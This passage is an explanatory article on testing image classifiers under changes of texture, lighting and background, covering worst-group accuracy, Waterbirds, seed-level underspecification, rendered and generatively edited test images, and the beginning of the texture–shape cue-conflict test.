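# Testing image classifiers under changes of texture, lighting and background

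## What do these tests examine, and what does average accuracy leave out?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "mug" or "school bus". Developers collect many correctly labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write rules for telling a mug from a bowl. Image classifiers sort photo libraries, screen medical scans and spot faulty parts on production lines.

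Researchers keep some labelled images out of training to form a test set. The share of these images that the classifier labels correctly is its aggregate accuracy, which people usually use to compare classifiers. In the standard set-up, the test images are drawn at random from the same source as the training images, so aggregate accuracy is a good estimate of how the classifier will do on more images like these. It does not guarantee similar results on other kinds of images, such as pictures of the same objects at dusk.

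The best-known source of such pictures is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest around it, which began in 2010 and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions. Their programs competed to recognise hundreds of kinds of object in millions of images. The usual classification task has 1,000 classes, and "ImageNet accuracy" normally means the share of held-out photographs for which a model's first choice of class is correct.

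### Four kinds of model

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, consists of layers of filters. Each filter slides across the picture, covering a small patch at a time, and responds wherever a certain pattern appears. The early layers respond to edges and spots of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. ResNet-50, a CNN with fifty layers, was used in many of the older experiments and is still a baseline in new ones.

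A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and relates each patch to all the others at every layer, so distant parts of the image can affect one another from the first layer. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe the difference between transformers and CNNs as one of built-in assumptions. The design of a CNN favours local patterns that may occur anywhere in the picture. A transformer starts with weaker assumptions, which makes it more flexible but means it needs more data.

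CLIP-type models differ from both in how they learn. They train on pictures with captions. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for the text, and training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and caption belong together. To classify an image, the user supplies the names of the candidate classes, and the model picks the name whose numbers are closest to the image's. The model can do this for classes it wasn't specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The network that processes the picture can itself be a CNN or a vision transformer.

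A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so it has to be prompted to act as a classifier. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-4-Scout the list of all 1,000 ImageNet class names and told them to reply with exactly one, guessing if unsure. Such a test partly measures the effect of the prompt's wording, which is mostly not a problem with the other model types. Being good at discussing images also doesn't guarantee that a model will label them well. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) cites an older comparison in which GPT-4V, a model from 2023, reached 60.6% on ImageNet with all the class names in its prompt, while a large CLIP model reached 74.8%. That comparison is weak evidence about today's vision-language models,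 but it is a reason to state the type and generation of model beside every result.

### Texture, lighting and background

A classifier could recognise a cat in a photograph from several cues, such as the animal's outline, the pattern of its fur, its colour or the sofa under it. Average accuracy doesn't show which cue produced a correct answer, and in ordinary photographs the cues usually point to the same class. To find out which cues a classifier depends on, a tester has to change one and leave the rest alone.

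Texture is a surface pattern whose local statistics stay roughly the same across a region, like fur, basket weave or brick. A texture test changes this pattern while keeping the object's outline, or changes the outline while keeping the pattern. Lighting covers the direction and colour of the light and the exposure, which is the amount of light that reaches the camera sensor. Photographers measure exposure in stops, and each stop doubles or halves the light. Dimming the lamp above a mug changes nearly every pixel value in its picture without changing the mug.

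Background is everything in the picture apart from the object, and it can cause errors in two separate ways. Cows in photographs tend to stand on grass and camels on sand. If that holds for the training images, grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it occurs with the class "cow" but isn't part of the cow. A classifier that has come to depend on the background in this way may label a cow on a beach as a camel. The second source of errors is clutter, which is the amount of other visual material around the object, whether or not it suggests a wrong class. A cow in a crowded market square has a cluttered background with nothing camel-like in it, while a cow on a bare dune has almost no clutter but a background that strongly suggests a camel. If a tester compares the market square only with a meadow and finds lower accuracy, the tester can't tell whether the crowd or the missing grass caused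 the drop.

Researchers use "spurious" more loosely than this. Ye and colleagues, for example, list texture with backgrounds and secondary objects as a possible source of spurious correlation. Texture can mislead a classifier just as a meadow in the background can, but a cat's fur is part of the cat. Reserving "spurious" for things outside the object makes it easier to tell which of the two problems an experiment has found.

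### What "qualitative" means

A qualitative test examines how a model's behaviour changes and on which images, usually with a small, deliberately varied set of pictures. "Qualitative" refers to the kind of question being investigated, and most of these tests produce counts and percentages as well as the tester's impressions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term "stress test" for any evaluation that checks one expected behaviour of a model with specially designed inputs. They distinguish three designs. In a stratified evaluation, the tester divides an existing test set into slices, which are subsets of images that share a condition, and compares the model's accuracy on each. In a shifted evaluation, the tester assembles a new test set in which the condition differs throughout, for instance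 by adding the same artificial blur to every picture. In a contrastive evaluation, the tester modifies individual images and compares the model's answers for each one before and after the change.

The contrastive design catches things that the other two can miss. Suppose someone photographs 100 mugs twice, once in bright light and once in dim light, which gives 100 paired images, and a classifier gets 80 right in each condition. The accuracy has not moved. It may be that the same 80 mugs came out right both times. It may equally be that the dim light cost the classifier ten mugs and gained it ten others, in which case one answer in five went from right to wrong or back, and the lighting plainly matters to this model. Only the pairs show which of these happened. (How many pairs such a conclusion needs is a question of its own.)

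### The average as a weighted mean

Suppose that every image in a test set belongs to exactly one slice. Let p_g be the share of the test images in slice g, and A_g the accuracy on that slice. Then the aggregate accuracy is

A = Σ p_g A_g

that is, the mean of the slice accuracies, each weighted by the size of its slice. It is only arithmetic, but it explains most of what an average can hide.

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 images, of which 900 are ordinary, 60 have low light and 40 show the object against an unusual background. Two models have the following results.

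| Slice | Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 95% (855 right) | 93% (837 right) |
| Low light | 60 | 60% (36 right) | 80% (48 right) |
| Unusual background | 40 | 40% (16 right) | 50% (20 right) |
| All images | 1,000 | 90.7% (907 right) | 90.5% (905 right) |

Model A's aggregate accuracy is 90.7%, 0.2 points higher than the other model's. This average does not show that model A is two points better on ordinary images but twenty points worse on low-light images. The two-point lead affects the average more because there are fifteen times as many ordinary images. The average also does not show that more than half of model A's errors (48 of 93) are on the tenth of the images outside the ordinary slice.

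A small change in the test set can also reverse the ranking. The weights p_g describe the test set, and whoever collected the pictures chose them, often unintentionally. If ten images moved from the ordinary slice to the low-light slice and the accuracy on each slice stayed the same, model B would score slightly higher than model A. If half of the pictures had low light, 46% were ordinary and 4% had unusual backgrounds, as might happen with a camera used mostly in the evening, model A would score 75.3% and model B 84.8%. Which classifier is better therefore depends on the mix of conditions, and anyone can use the slice accuracies to work it out for the mix they expect.

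A small group of images also can't lower average accuracy by much, even if a model gets all of them wrong. When 40 of 1,000 images have unusual backgrounds, getting every one wrong instead of right lowers the overall score by four percentage points. Model A, which gets 40% of these images right, would still score 89.1% overall if it got none of them right.

### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

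One remedy is to report the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest A_g across all the slices. In the invented example it is 40% for model A and 50% for model B, which reverses their ranking by average accuracy. The size of a slice no longer affects the score, but it still affects how much anyone should trust the score.

The standard real example is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new scenes. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or a landbird (every other species). The scenes show water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious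 feature by construction. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on general images, trained it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and measured an average test accuracy of 97.3%. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, accuracy was 60.0%, where random guessing between the two classes would give 50%. The same model was 100% accurate on the training images in every group, including the rare ones, so its training accuracy gave no sign of the problem.

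The 97.3% is a weighted mean. Because their test set was balanced, Sagawa and colleagues computed the accuracy for each group and weighted it by that group's share of the imbalanced training set. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, about 1.2%, so a model could misclassify every waterbird on land in the test set and lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy.

Something similar happened in another of their runs. When they stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. They also trained a ResNet-50 for one pass with group DRO, a procedure that shifts weight during training towards whichever group has the highest loss. Its average accuracy was 93.2% and its worst-group accuracy was 86.0%. Choosing by average accuracy would favour the first model by 0.6 points, even though it misclassifies more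 than nine in ten images in its worst group.

These are results from 2019, for one CNN design. Waterbirds has stayed in use, and a paper from August 2026, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, still takes the minimum over the same four groups as its measure. Newer results come from Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, who tested several kinds of model:

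| Model | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained without the rare combinations | 68.4% | 33.4% |
| CLIP-type model (large vision transformer), zero-shot | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking (vision-language model), told to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |

The averages here are not comparable with the 97.3% above, because Roder and Schweighofer counted every test image equally. The second row shows the effect of removing the exceptions from the training data, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. These were 5% of the training set, and the average fell by 25 points without them. The training-set weights used in 2019 would probably have hidden much of that fall. The vision-language model's performance dropped significantly when the instruction didn't ask it to ignore the background.

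The background may not be the cause of the low worst-group accuracy in the CLIP row. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes the point, about a different background benchmark, that a loss of accuracy can instead reflect confusion between similar classes. "Landbird" is not a word that people often put in captions, and a model that favoured one of the two class names regardless of the scene would also have a low worst-group accuracy. Attributing the failure to the background requires comparing accuracy for the same class on both backgrounds, which worst-group accuracy alone does not show.

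Further training can close much of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, so a low worst-group accuracy is not a fixed property of a type of model. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 92.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for a CLIP model with a CNN image encoder, after retraining the model's last layer with extra weight on the images that had been hard for it to classify.

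Whatever the training method, worst-group accuracy can be measured only after somebody has defined the groups. Sagawa and colleagues knew which background each bird had because they had pasted it there. In an ordinary photo collection, nobody has marked the pictures with low light or odd backgrounds, and a group that nobody has thought of is left out of the comparison even if the classifier does worst on it. One purpose of small, deliberately varied tests is to find out which groups should be measured separately.

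### Equal scores, different models

A model's average accuracy can hide a weakness on some slices of the data. D'Amour and colleagues found a further problem that arises even when two models have the same average and were trained the same way.

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, both of which depend on a number called the random seed. Repeating the training with another seed produces different weights but nearly the same test accuracy. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many such models, equally good on held-out data from the training source, and has no means of choosing among them. This matters if the models behave differently on data from other sources, and D'Amour and colleagues claim that they often do.

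They illustrate the idea with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of infection D. In the early weeks, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only that difference. Many pairs of values fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure finds depends on its arbitrary starting point.

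The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, differing only in their random seed. The copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, so by the usual measure they were interchangeable. The researchers then tested all 50 on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage to the same test photographs, using the highest level of damage. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a much larger CNN, in the same way. The BiT copies shared a first round of training on a separate collection of 300 million images and differed only in their final training on ImageNet.

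| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

Mean accuracy falls, steeply in places, but that was already known in 2020. The experiment's main finding is the spread between copies of the same model, shown in brackets. For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images is more than twenty times the spread on ordinary images, and a copy one standard deviation above the mean is almost five points more accurate than a copy one standard deviation below it. Accuracy on ordinary images showed no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the damaged sets, so no one could have used it to pick out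 the sturdier copies beforehand. The spread did not grow as much under every change, and the copies stayed fairly close together when brightness changed. The bigger model was far more accurate in every row, but it varied more than ResNet-50 when contrast changed.

The copies also differed in which images they got wrong. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary test images and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Some of that increase is expected, because models that are wrong more often have more ways to disagree. But D'Amour and colleagues also found that some copies were consistently better on ObjectNet than randomly scattered errors would explain.

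Underspecification is a different failure from the one Waterbirds was built to provoke. In the Waterbirds training data, the background helps predict the label, so one would expect every copy of the model to learn to use it to some degree. Under underspecification, the training data don't determine which features a copy uses, so this depends on the random seed.

Later work has supported and sharpened the central finding. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried 50 random seeds for the final training of pretrained models on ImageNet. Accuracy had a standard deviation of around 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by about half a point. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed that picking the best seed achieves almost nothing. He trained 60,000 copies of a small CNN on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny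 pictures in ten classes, and split its test set in two. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage came almost entirely from the particular images in the first half.

Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy truly differed after removing the noise from a limited test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It was 0.257 points, more than seven times as much, on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings, removing most of the usual texture and colour. Among any 50 copies, one can expect two to differ by over a point on the drawings. He could not explain why real differences appear specifically when the test images differ from the training images.

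Researchers are still working out what this means for claims that one model beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) revisits an earlier estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues. They estimated that the chance of a false claim of superiority was above 5% in 86% of the medical imaging classification papers they examined. Their estimate left out the variation between seeds, and when it is included, such a claim requires more evidence.

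A test result under changed conditions applies only to the trained copy that was tested. A second copy trained with the same recipe needs its own test before anyone relies on it, even if its reported accuracy is the same. A claim about a whole type of model, such as that vision transformers cope better with dim light than CNNs, requires testing several copies of each type, because a difference between single copies may be due to the random seed.

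## How are test images made so that only one condition changes?

When a classifier does worse on one set of pictures than on another, the cause may be the condition the tester meant to change or anything else that differs between the two sets. For example, if the dim pictures of a mug were taken with a different camera from the bright ones, or happen to show the handle turned away, a drop in accuracy on the dim pictures is poor evidence about the effect of dim light.

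Paired images that differ in only one condition rule out most of these rival explanations. There are five main ways to get such pairs, or close approximations.

| Method | What stays fixed | What else can change by accident | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing the mug under controlled conditions | The mug, its position and the camera | Shadows, reflections, automatic camera settings | A person's time for every picture |
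| Editing an existing photograph | Every pixel outside the edit | Cut edges, missing shadows, light that doesn't match | An outline of the mug, if the edit is local |
| Rendering a 3D scene | Every setting that the program does not vary | Light that comes with a new background | A 3D model of every object |
| Editing or generating with a generative model | Whatever the model happens to preserve | Anything, including the mug | Checking the results |
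| Sorting natural photographs by condition | Only the class | The mug itself, the viewpoint, the camera, the place | Labelling the conditions |

### Taking, editing and sorting photographs

To photograph a mug for a lighting test, the tester puts the camera on a tripod, leaves the mug in place and dims the lamp. The change in light is real, so the test doesn't depend on how well a program can imitate it. A camera in automatic mode will compensate for the dimmer lamp, so the tester has to set the exposure and focus by hand. Backgrounds are harder to change on their own, because carrying the mug from the kitchen to the garden also changes the light on it. Taking many such photographs also requires a lot of labor. ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, took 5,982 workers to collect, according to *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its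 pictures still vary several conditions at once.

Editing an existing photograph takes much less work than staging a new one. A program can darken every pixel, or cut out a mug and paste it onto a beach. Darkening imitates low exposure only roughly, since a real dim photograph also has more noise. The pasted mug keeps the lighting of the kitchen where it was photographed and casts no shadow on the sand. Zhang and colleagues criticise ImageNet-9, a background test made by cutting and pasting, for its deformed and misplaced objects. For texture, the usual tool is style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

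A classifier may react to traces of editing instead of the new condition. To check for this, the tester makes a control edit, which applies the same processing without changing the condition. For example, the tester cuts out the mug and pastes it back into the original kitchen. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of the original photographs right, 76% of the control edits and 65% of the beach pictures. Cutting and pasting accounts for about four of the fifteen percentage points lost, and the beach for about eleven. Pasting the mug into a second kitchen is a stricter control, because the cut edge is then against unfamiliar surroundings, as it is on the beach.

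Testers can also sort ordinary photographs without processing them. They collect photographs of mugs and label each one by its lighting or setting, which gives groups of real pictures but no pairs in which only the lighting or setting changes. The mugs photographed outdoors are often different mugs, perhaps enamel camping mugs, seen from further away. *PUG* (2023) raises this objection to NICO++, a collection of natural photographs grouped by setting. The object and the background both differ from picture to picture, so when a classifier fails, nobody can tell which caused it.

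### Rendering: 3DB

A rendering program computes a picture from a description of a scene, which lists the shape and material of each object, the lights and the camera. The program can change one entry without altering the others. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a testing system that does this with Blender, a widely used 3D program.

A user of 3DB begins by collecting 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise and environments to put them in. Leclerc and colleagues took some scanned objects from an existing collection and bought and scanned others. For their comparison with real photographs, they also adjusted the materials by hand, because scanning doesn't capture how shiny a surface is. The user then picks the controls, which are the conditions the program may vary. The system comes with more than ten, including orientation, zoom and surface texture,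 and users can write their own. A search policy determines which combinations of settings to render, for example every point on a grid. 3DB renders each scene, runs the classifier on it and records the output with the settings, so the user can examine one control while holding the others fixed or averaging over them.

Leclerc and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small CNN that scores 69.8% on ImageNet, in all their experiments. They first rendered objects from 16 classes in easy poses against plain white. ResNet-18 labelled every baseball and lemon correctly but got the mug right only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the mugs in ImageNet's own test photographs. The mug is an awkward subject for testing this classifier because accuracy that low can't fall much further.

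Leclerc and colleagues rendered a mug in 408 environments, from varying viewpoints. The classifier did best in environments tagged as skies, fields and mountains, and worst in those tagged as indoor, city and building, even though one might expect a classifier that relies on context to do best indoors, where mugs usually are. Leclerc and colleagues attribute this to clutter, because accuracy tended to be lower when a background contained more edges.

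That may well be right, but the environments were panoramic photographs that also lit the mug, so swapping an open field for a living room changed both the background and the lighting. A renderer can separate them by lighting the mug from one panorama and showing another behind it.

A later experiment with the same mug kept much more of the scene constant. The researchers had noticed that accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible, and they suspected that ResNet-18 was relying on the coffee that usually fills the mugs in ImageNet photographs. So one of them wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid in only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its answers towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup"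 or "pill bottle". The test took less than a day, from the idea to the finished plot.

The texture control produced images less like everyday scenes by wrapping eight objects in seven animal skins. For images that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly with the original surface, the new skins cut accuracy by 90–95%.

A classifier might fail on rendered mugs for reasons that don't apply to real ones. Leclerc and colleagues tested this by building a 3D copy of a real studio. For each of several objects, they chose five renders that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five that it had got wrong. They then arranged the real object to match each render, using a phone app that laid the render over the camera view, and photographed it. The classifier was right on both versions or wrong on both in 85% of cases. Because half of the chosen renders were failures, agreement would have been about 50% if results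 on renders and photographs were unrelated. Agreement was higher for plain materials, including the mug's, than for metal tools. This is good evidence for one room and one CNN, and the test would be worth repeating with newer models.

The more complex scenes took about 15 seconds each to render, and the work can be spread over many machines.

### Rendering: PUG

The PUG datasets come from Unreal Engine, a game engine that needs about one second per picture on a single graphics card. One of them, PUG: ImageNet, has 88,328 pictures of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, and it varies one factor at a time. *PUG* reports results for eleven models from 2023 or earlier, including these four:

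| Model | ImageNet photographs | Texture varied | Light varied | Background varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 81.5% | 27.0% | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| ViT-Large (vision transformer) | 85.8% | 42.9% | 8.9% | 34.6% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 83.6% | 40.1% | 19.1% | 42.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (CLIP-type) | 72.8% | 41.1% | 4.3% | 33.0% |

ResNet-50 scores 81.5% on photographs and almost 68 points lower on renders with changed lighting. Part of that gap must come from the move to rendered objects, as the 3DB mug suggests, but we can't work out how much because the table has no column for renders with nothing changed. The figures also depend on how extreme the chosen values were. The same classifier would score lower if more of the seven light levels were dark. Comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns, and the models rank differently there than on photographs.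 *PUG* found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and robustness to these factors.

Varying one factor at a time keeps the dataset small. Rendering every combination of the values in PUG: ImageNet would take about 6.6 billion pictures, or about two hundred years on one graphics card. But a dataset that varies one factor at a time can't reveal failures that occur only when two factors change together. Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18 usually recognised a rendered orange at double zoom but missed it at that zoom in a well-lit mountain scene. PUG: Animals, a companion set with far fewer objects, contains all 215,040 combinations of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles.

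### Generative editing: LANCE

Rendering needs a 3D model of every object, and a convincing snowstorm is hard to render. A text-to-image diffusion model avoids both problems. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step to produce an image that matches a written description. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model to edit real photographs automatically.

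For a photograph of the mug, a captioning model might write "a white mug on a wooden table". A language model then changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the kind of picture (a painting instead of a photograph). Prabhu and colleagues do not include lighting, but say that users could add it. A filter removes captions that replace the labelled object. The system next works out the noise and settings from which the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, would reproduce the original photograph. It runs the model again with the new caption, reusing part of the original layout. A CLIP model checks that the change in the picture matches the change in the caption, and the classifier under test labels both versions.

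Prabhu and colleagues applied this to 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context, such as "dog sled" and "howler monkey". As a control, they also put each photograph through the same inversion and redrawing with its caption unchanged.

| Model | Original photographs | Control edit | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
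| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP (CLIP-type) | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

The control edit had almost no effect on the classifiers, so redrawing a photograph doesn't by itself confuse them. Background edits had the largest average effect on the classifiers' confidence in the right class.

The control cannot detect damage that occurs only when the caption changes. For example, an edit from "woman" to "lifeguard" also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. For the class "space bar", changing a typewriter into a stapler removed the space bar.

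Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited images and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. Prabhu and colleagues consider edits that make the label wrong too rare to matter much, but the accuracy losses are also small. If 5% of the edited images no longer show the labelled object, and ResNet-50 would otherwise have classified 80% of those correctly, wrong labels could explain about four of the 5.8 percentage points it lost. Fifty images are too few to estimate the 5% precisely, so the true share could be lower or higher.

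Some classes, such as "swimming cap", also yielded more usable edits than others, such as "hockey puck". Because the accuracies in the table are averages over each whole set, part of the difference between them could come from this change in the mix of classes. Comparing each edited image with its own original, as Prabhu and colleagues do for confidence, avoids this problem.

### Generating from scratch: ImageNet-D

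A tester can also ask an image generator for "a mug made of leather" instead of editing a photograph. Zhang and colleagues did this for 113 classes, combining each with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Each image is generated separately, so the leather mug has a different shape and viewpoint from any other mug, and there are no pairs of images that differ in only one condition.

The published test set, ImageNet-D, contains only pictures that four models misclassified, three of them CLIP-type. Before this selection, a large CLIP model classified about 94–96% of the full pool correctly, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs. On the final 4,835 pictures, a smaller CLIP model not used in the selection scored 21.9%, compared with 68.0% on ImageNet.

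Zhang and colleagues also applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the smaller CLIP model scored 11.1% on them. They take this as a sign that generated pictures are about as good as natural ones for finding failures that models share. It also means that selection alone can produce a fall as large as CLIP's on the generated pictures, so the 21.9% is not an estimate of how much unusual backgrounds or materials lower accuracy.

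Selecting pictures that models get wrong also concentrates bad labels, because every model appears to fail on a picture labeled "mug" that doesn't show a mug. Suppose 2% of 10,000 generated pictures show the wrong thing, and all four models fail on 3% of the good ones. The selected set then has 200 bad pictures and 294 good ones. Human checking is therefore essential. Zhang and colleagues had graduate students check the pictures first, and then 679 paid workers, who agreed on 91% of the labels.

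### Checking generated edits

Images from newer generators still need to be checked. *DRAGON* (2025), which collects images from 25 diffusion models, warns against treating the ImageNet class in a prompt as the true label, because the image may not show that class faithfully.

Images should be checked both before and after an edit. The protocol in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) keeps an image for editing only if it contains the subject and the original attribute and lacks the new one. If a plain mug is to become striped, for example, the image must show a mug that is plain and has no stripes. The edit succeeds if the mug is still there, the plain surface has gone and the stripes have appeared. The protocol separately counts how often the subject disappears. A vision-language model makes these checks, and it is a different model from the one that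 helped choose the images, so that no model evaluates its own choices.

The parts of the picture that an edit should leave unchanged need a separate check. *CoCoEdit* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) outlines the region that each edit should affect and compares the remaining pixels with the original. It uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which is 20 log₁₀(R/E), where R is the full range of pixel values and E is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two pictures. FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model from 2025, averaged 24.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of roughly 6% of the full range. Qwen-Image-Edit, from the same year, averaged 19.5 decibels, or roughly 11%, but followed instructions better. Further training that rewarded unchanged pixels improved both FLUX.1 Kontext's PSNR and its ability to follow instructions, so improving one does not have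 to worsen the other.

Difference maps, which colour each pixel by how much it has changed, show where an edit has made unintended changes. In *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit visibly altered a fox and a woman's appearance although the instructions were about other things. Such changes are a particular problem when testing classifiers. If a model told to put a mug on a beach also reshapes the handle, a classifier's wrong answer may have nothing to do with the beach.

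Pixel comparisons can also be too strict, because shifting the whole picture slightly changes many pixels but leaves the mug looking the same. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks edits by FLUX.2 and Gemini with a method that allows for small shifts and then requires enough change inside the outlined region and little outside it. *GEditBench v2* (2026) instead has an AI judge identify what the instruction targets, ignore that part, and decide which of two edits better preserved everything else. This is convenient when nobody has drawn outlines, but Wu and colleagues found that such judges miss fine differences, including a changed posture, so relying on a judge alone would be unwise when testing the mug's shape or texture.

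The outline checks do not help much with lighting. An instruction that turns day into dusk should change every pixel, and *ACEdit* (2026) points out that when an edit affects the whole image, comparing the result with the source no longer separates wanted changes from unwanted ones. It is better to change the lighting with a lamp or a renderer.

### Graded series

A single pair of images tests a change at only one strength. A graded series applies the same change at increasing strengths, for instance by photographing a mug at full light and then one, two and three stops darker. With a lamp or a renderer, this requires only a few more settings.

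Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made it possible with a diffusion model. They trained a small correction to the model's weights for each combination of class and condition, such as "mug" and "mug in snow", and added it in adjustable amounts:

θ* = θ + s · θ_c

θ stands for the original weights, θ_c for the correction and s for its strength. Every picture in a series starts from the same random noise, and the correction applies only after the early steps of generation, which settle the layout. The mug therefore keeps roughly its shape and position while the snow deepens. The picture at s = 0 is a control, because it comes from the same generator without the snow.

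The published benchmark covers 14 changes of weather and style at five strengths, and Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on it. The ranking of the classifiers depended on the kind of change and its strength, so testing at only one strength could have put a different classifier first. They also record a failure point for each picture, the lowest strength s at which the classifier gets it wrong. Two classifiers with the same average accuracy can have different failure points if one fails on a few pictures at low strengths while the other fails on many, but only at high strengths. A classifier may also get a picture right again at a higher strength, so its answers at every strength are worth keeping.

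The label becomes less reliable as the effect gets stronger, because enough snow will bury the mug. Without a filter, buried mugs would count as the classifier's mistakes. Dünkel and colleagues labelled a sample by hand and used it to compare two automatic filters. An older method, which uses a CLIP model to score how well each picture matches the class name, caught 90% of the pictures that had lost their object but also threw out 36% of the good ones. Their own filter, which also compares each picture with its unsnowed original, caught 88% and threw out 12%. The good pictures that the older filter discarded were disproportionately hard to classify, so ResNet-50's accuracy appeared to fall less than it did on the hand-labelled set.

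Without a trained correction, it is safer to make each image in a series, such as one with increasing snow, by editing the original photograph with a stronger instruction each time. If each edit starts from the previous result, unrequested changes accumulate. *ACEdit* measured this after ten successive edits on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means no unrequested changes. The unmodified editing model scored 3.03, and a method designed to limit the problem scored 3.85.

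## What do classifiers do when texture and shape disagree?

Ordinary photographs rarely show whether a classifier is using an object's shape or its texture, because both usually point to the same class. Many researchers once assumed that CNNs rely mainly on shape, combining edges into parts such as ears and wheels, and then into whole objects. Some experiments suggested that texture mattered more. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested the two explanations against each other in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.

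The researchers first tested four ImageNet-trained CNNs on images with some cues removed. The CNNs recognised greyscale photographs about as well as colour ones, but they did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider for edge drawings. These errors could mean that the CNNs need texture, but they could also come from the unfamiliar style, because the CNNs had trained on photographs and had never seen anything like a silhouette. The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs and combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

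### The cue-conflict test

The test has five steps.

1. The researchers chose 16 everyday categories: five kinds of animal (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five kinds of vehicle (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard).
2. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An elephant's texture is a close-up of its skin. Bottles have no such distinctive surface, so a bottle texture is a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four CNNs classified correctly.
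3. They merged the pictures by style transfer. The algorithm adjusts an image until a CNN's internal responses to it match the object photograph in their layout and the texture picture in their overall statistics. One result is a cat with elephant skin. Five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category made 1,280 images. The analysis leaves out the 80 images in which both cues came from the same category.
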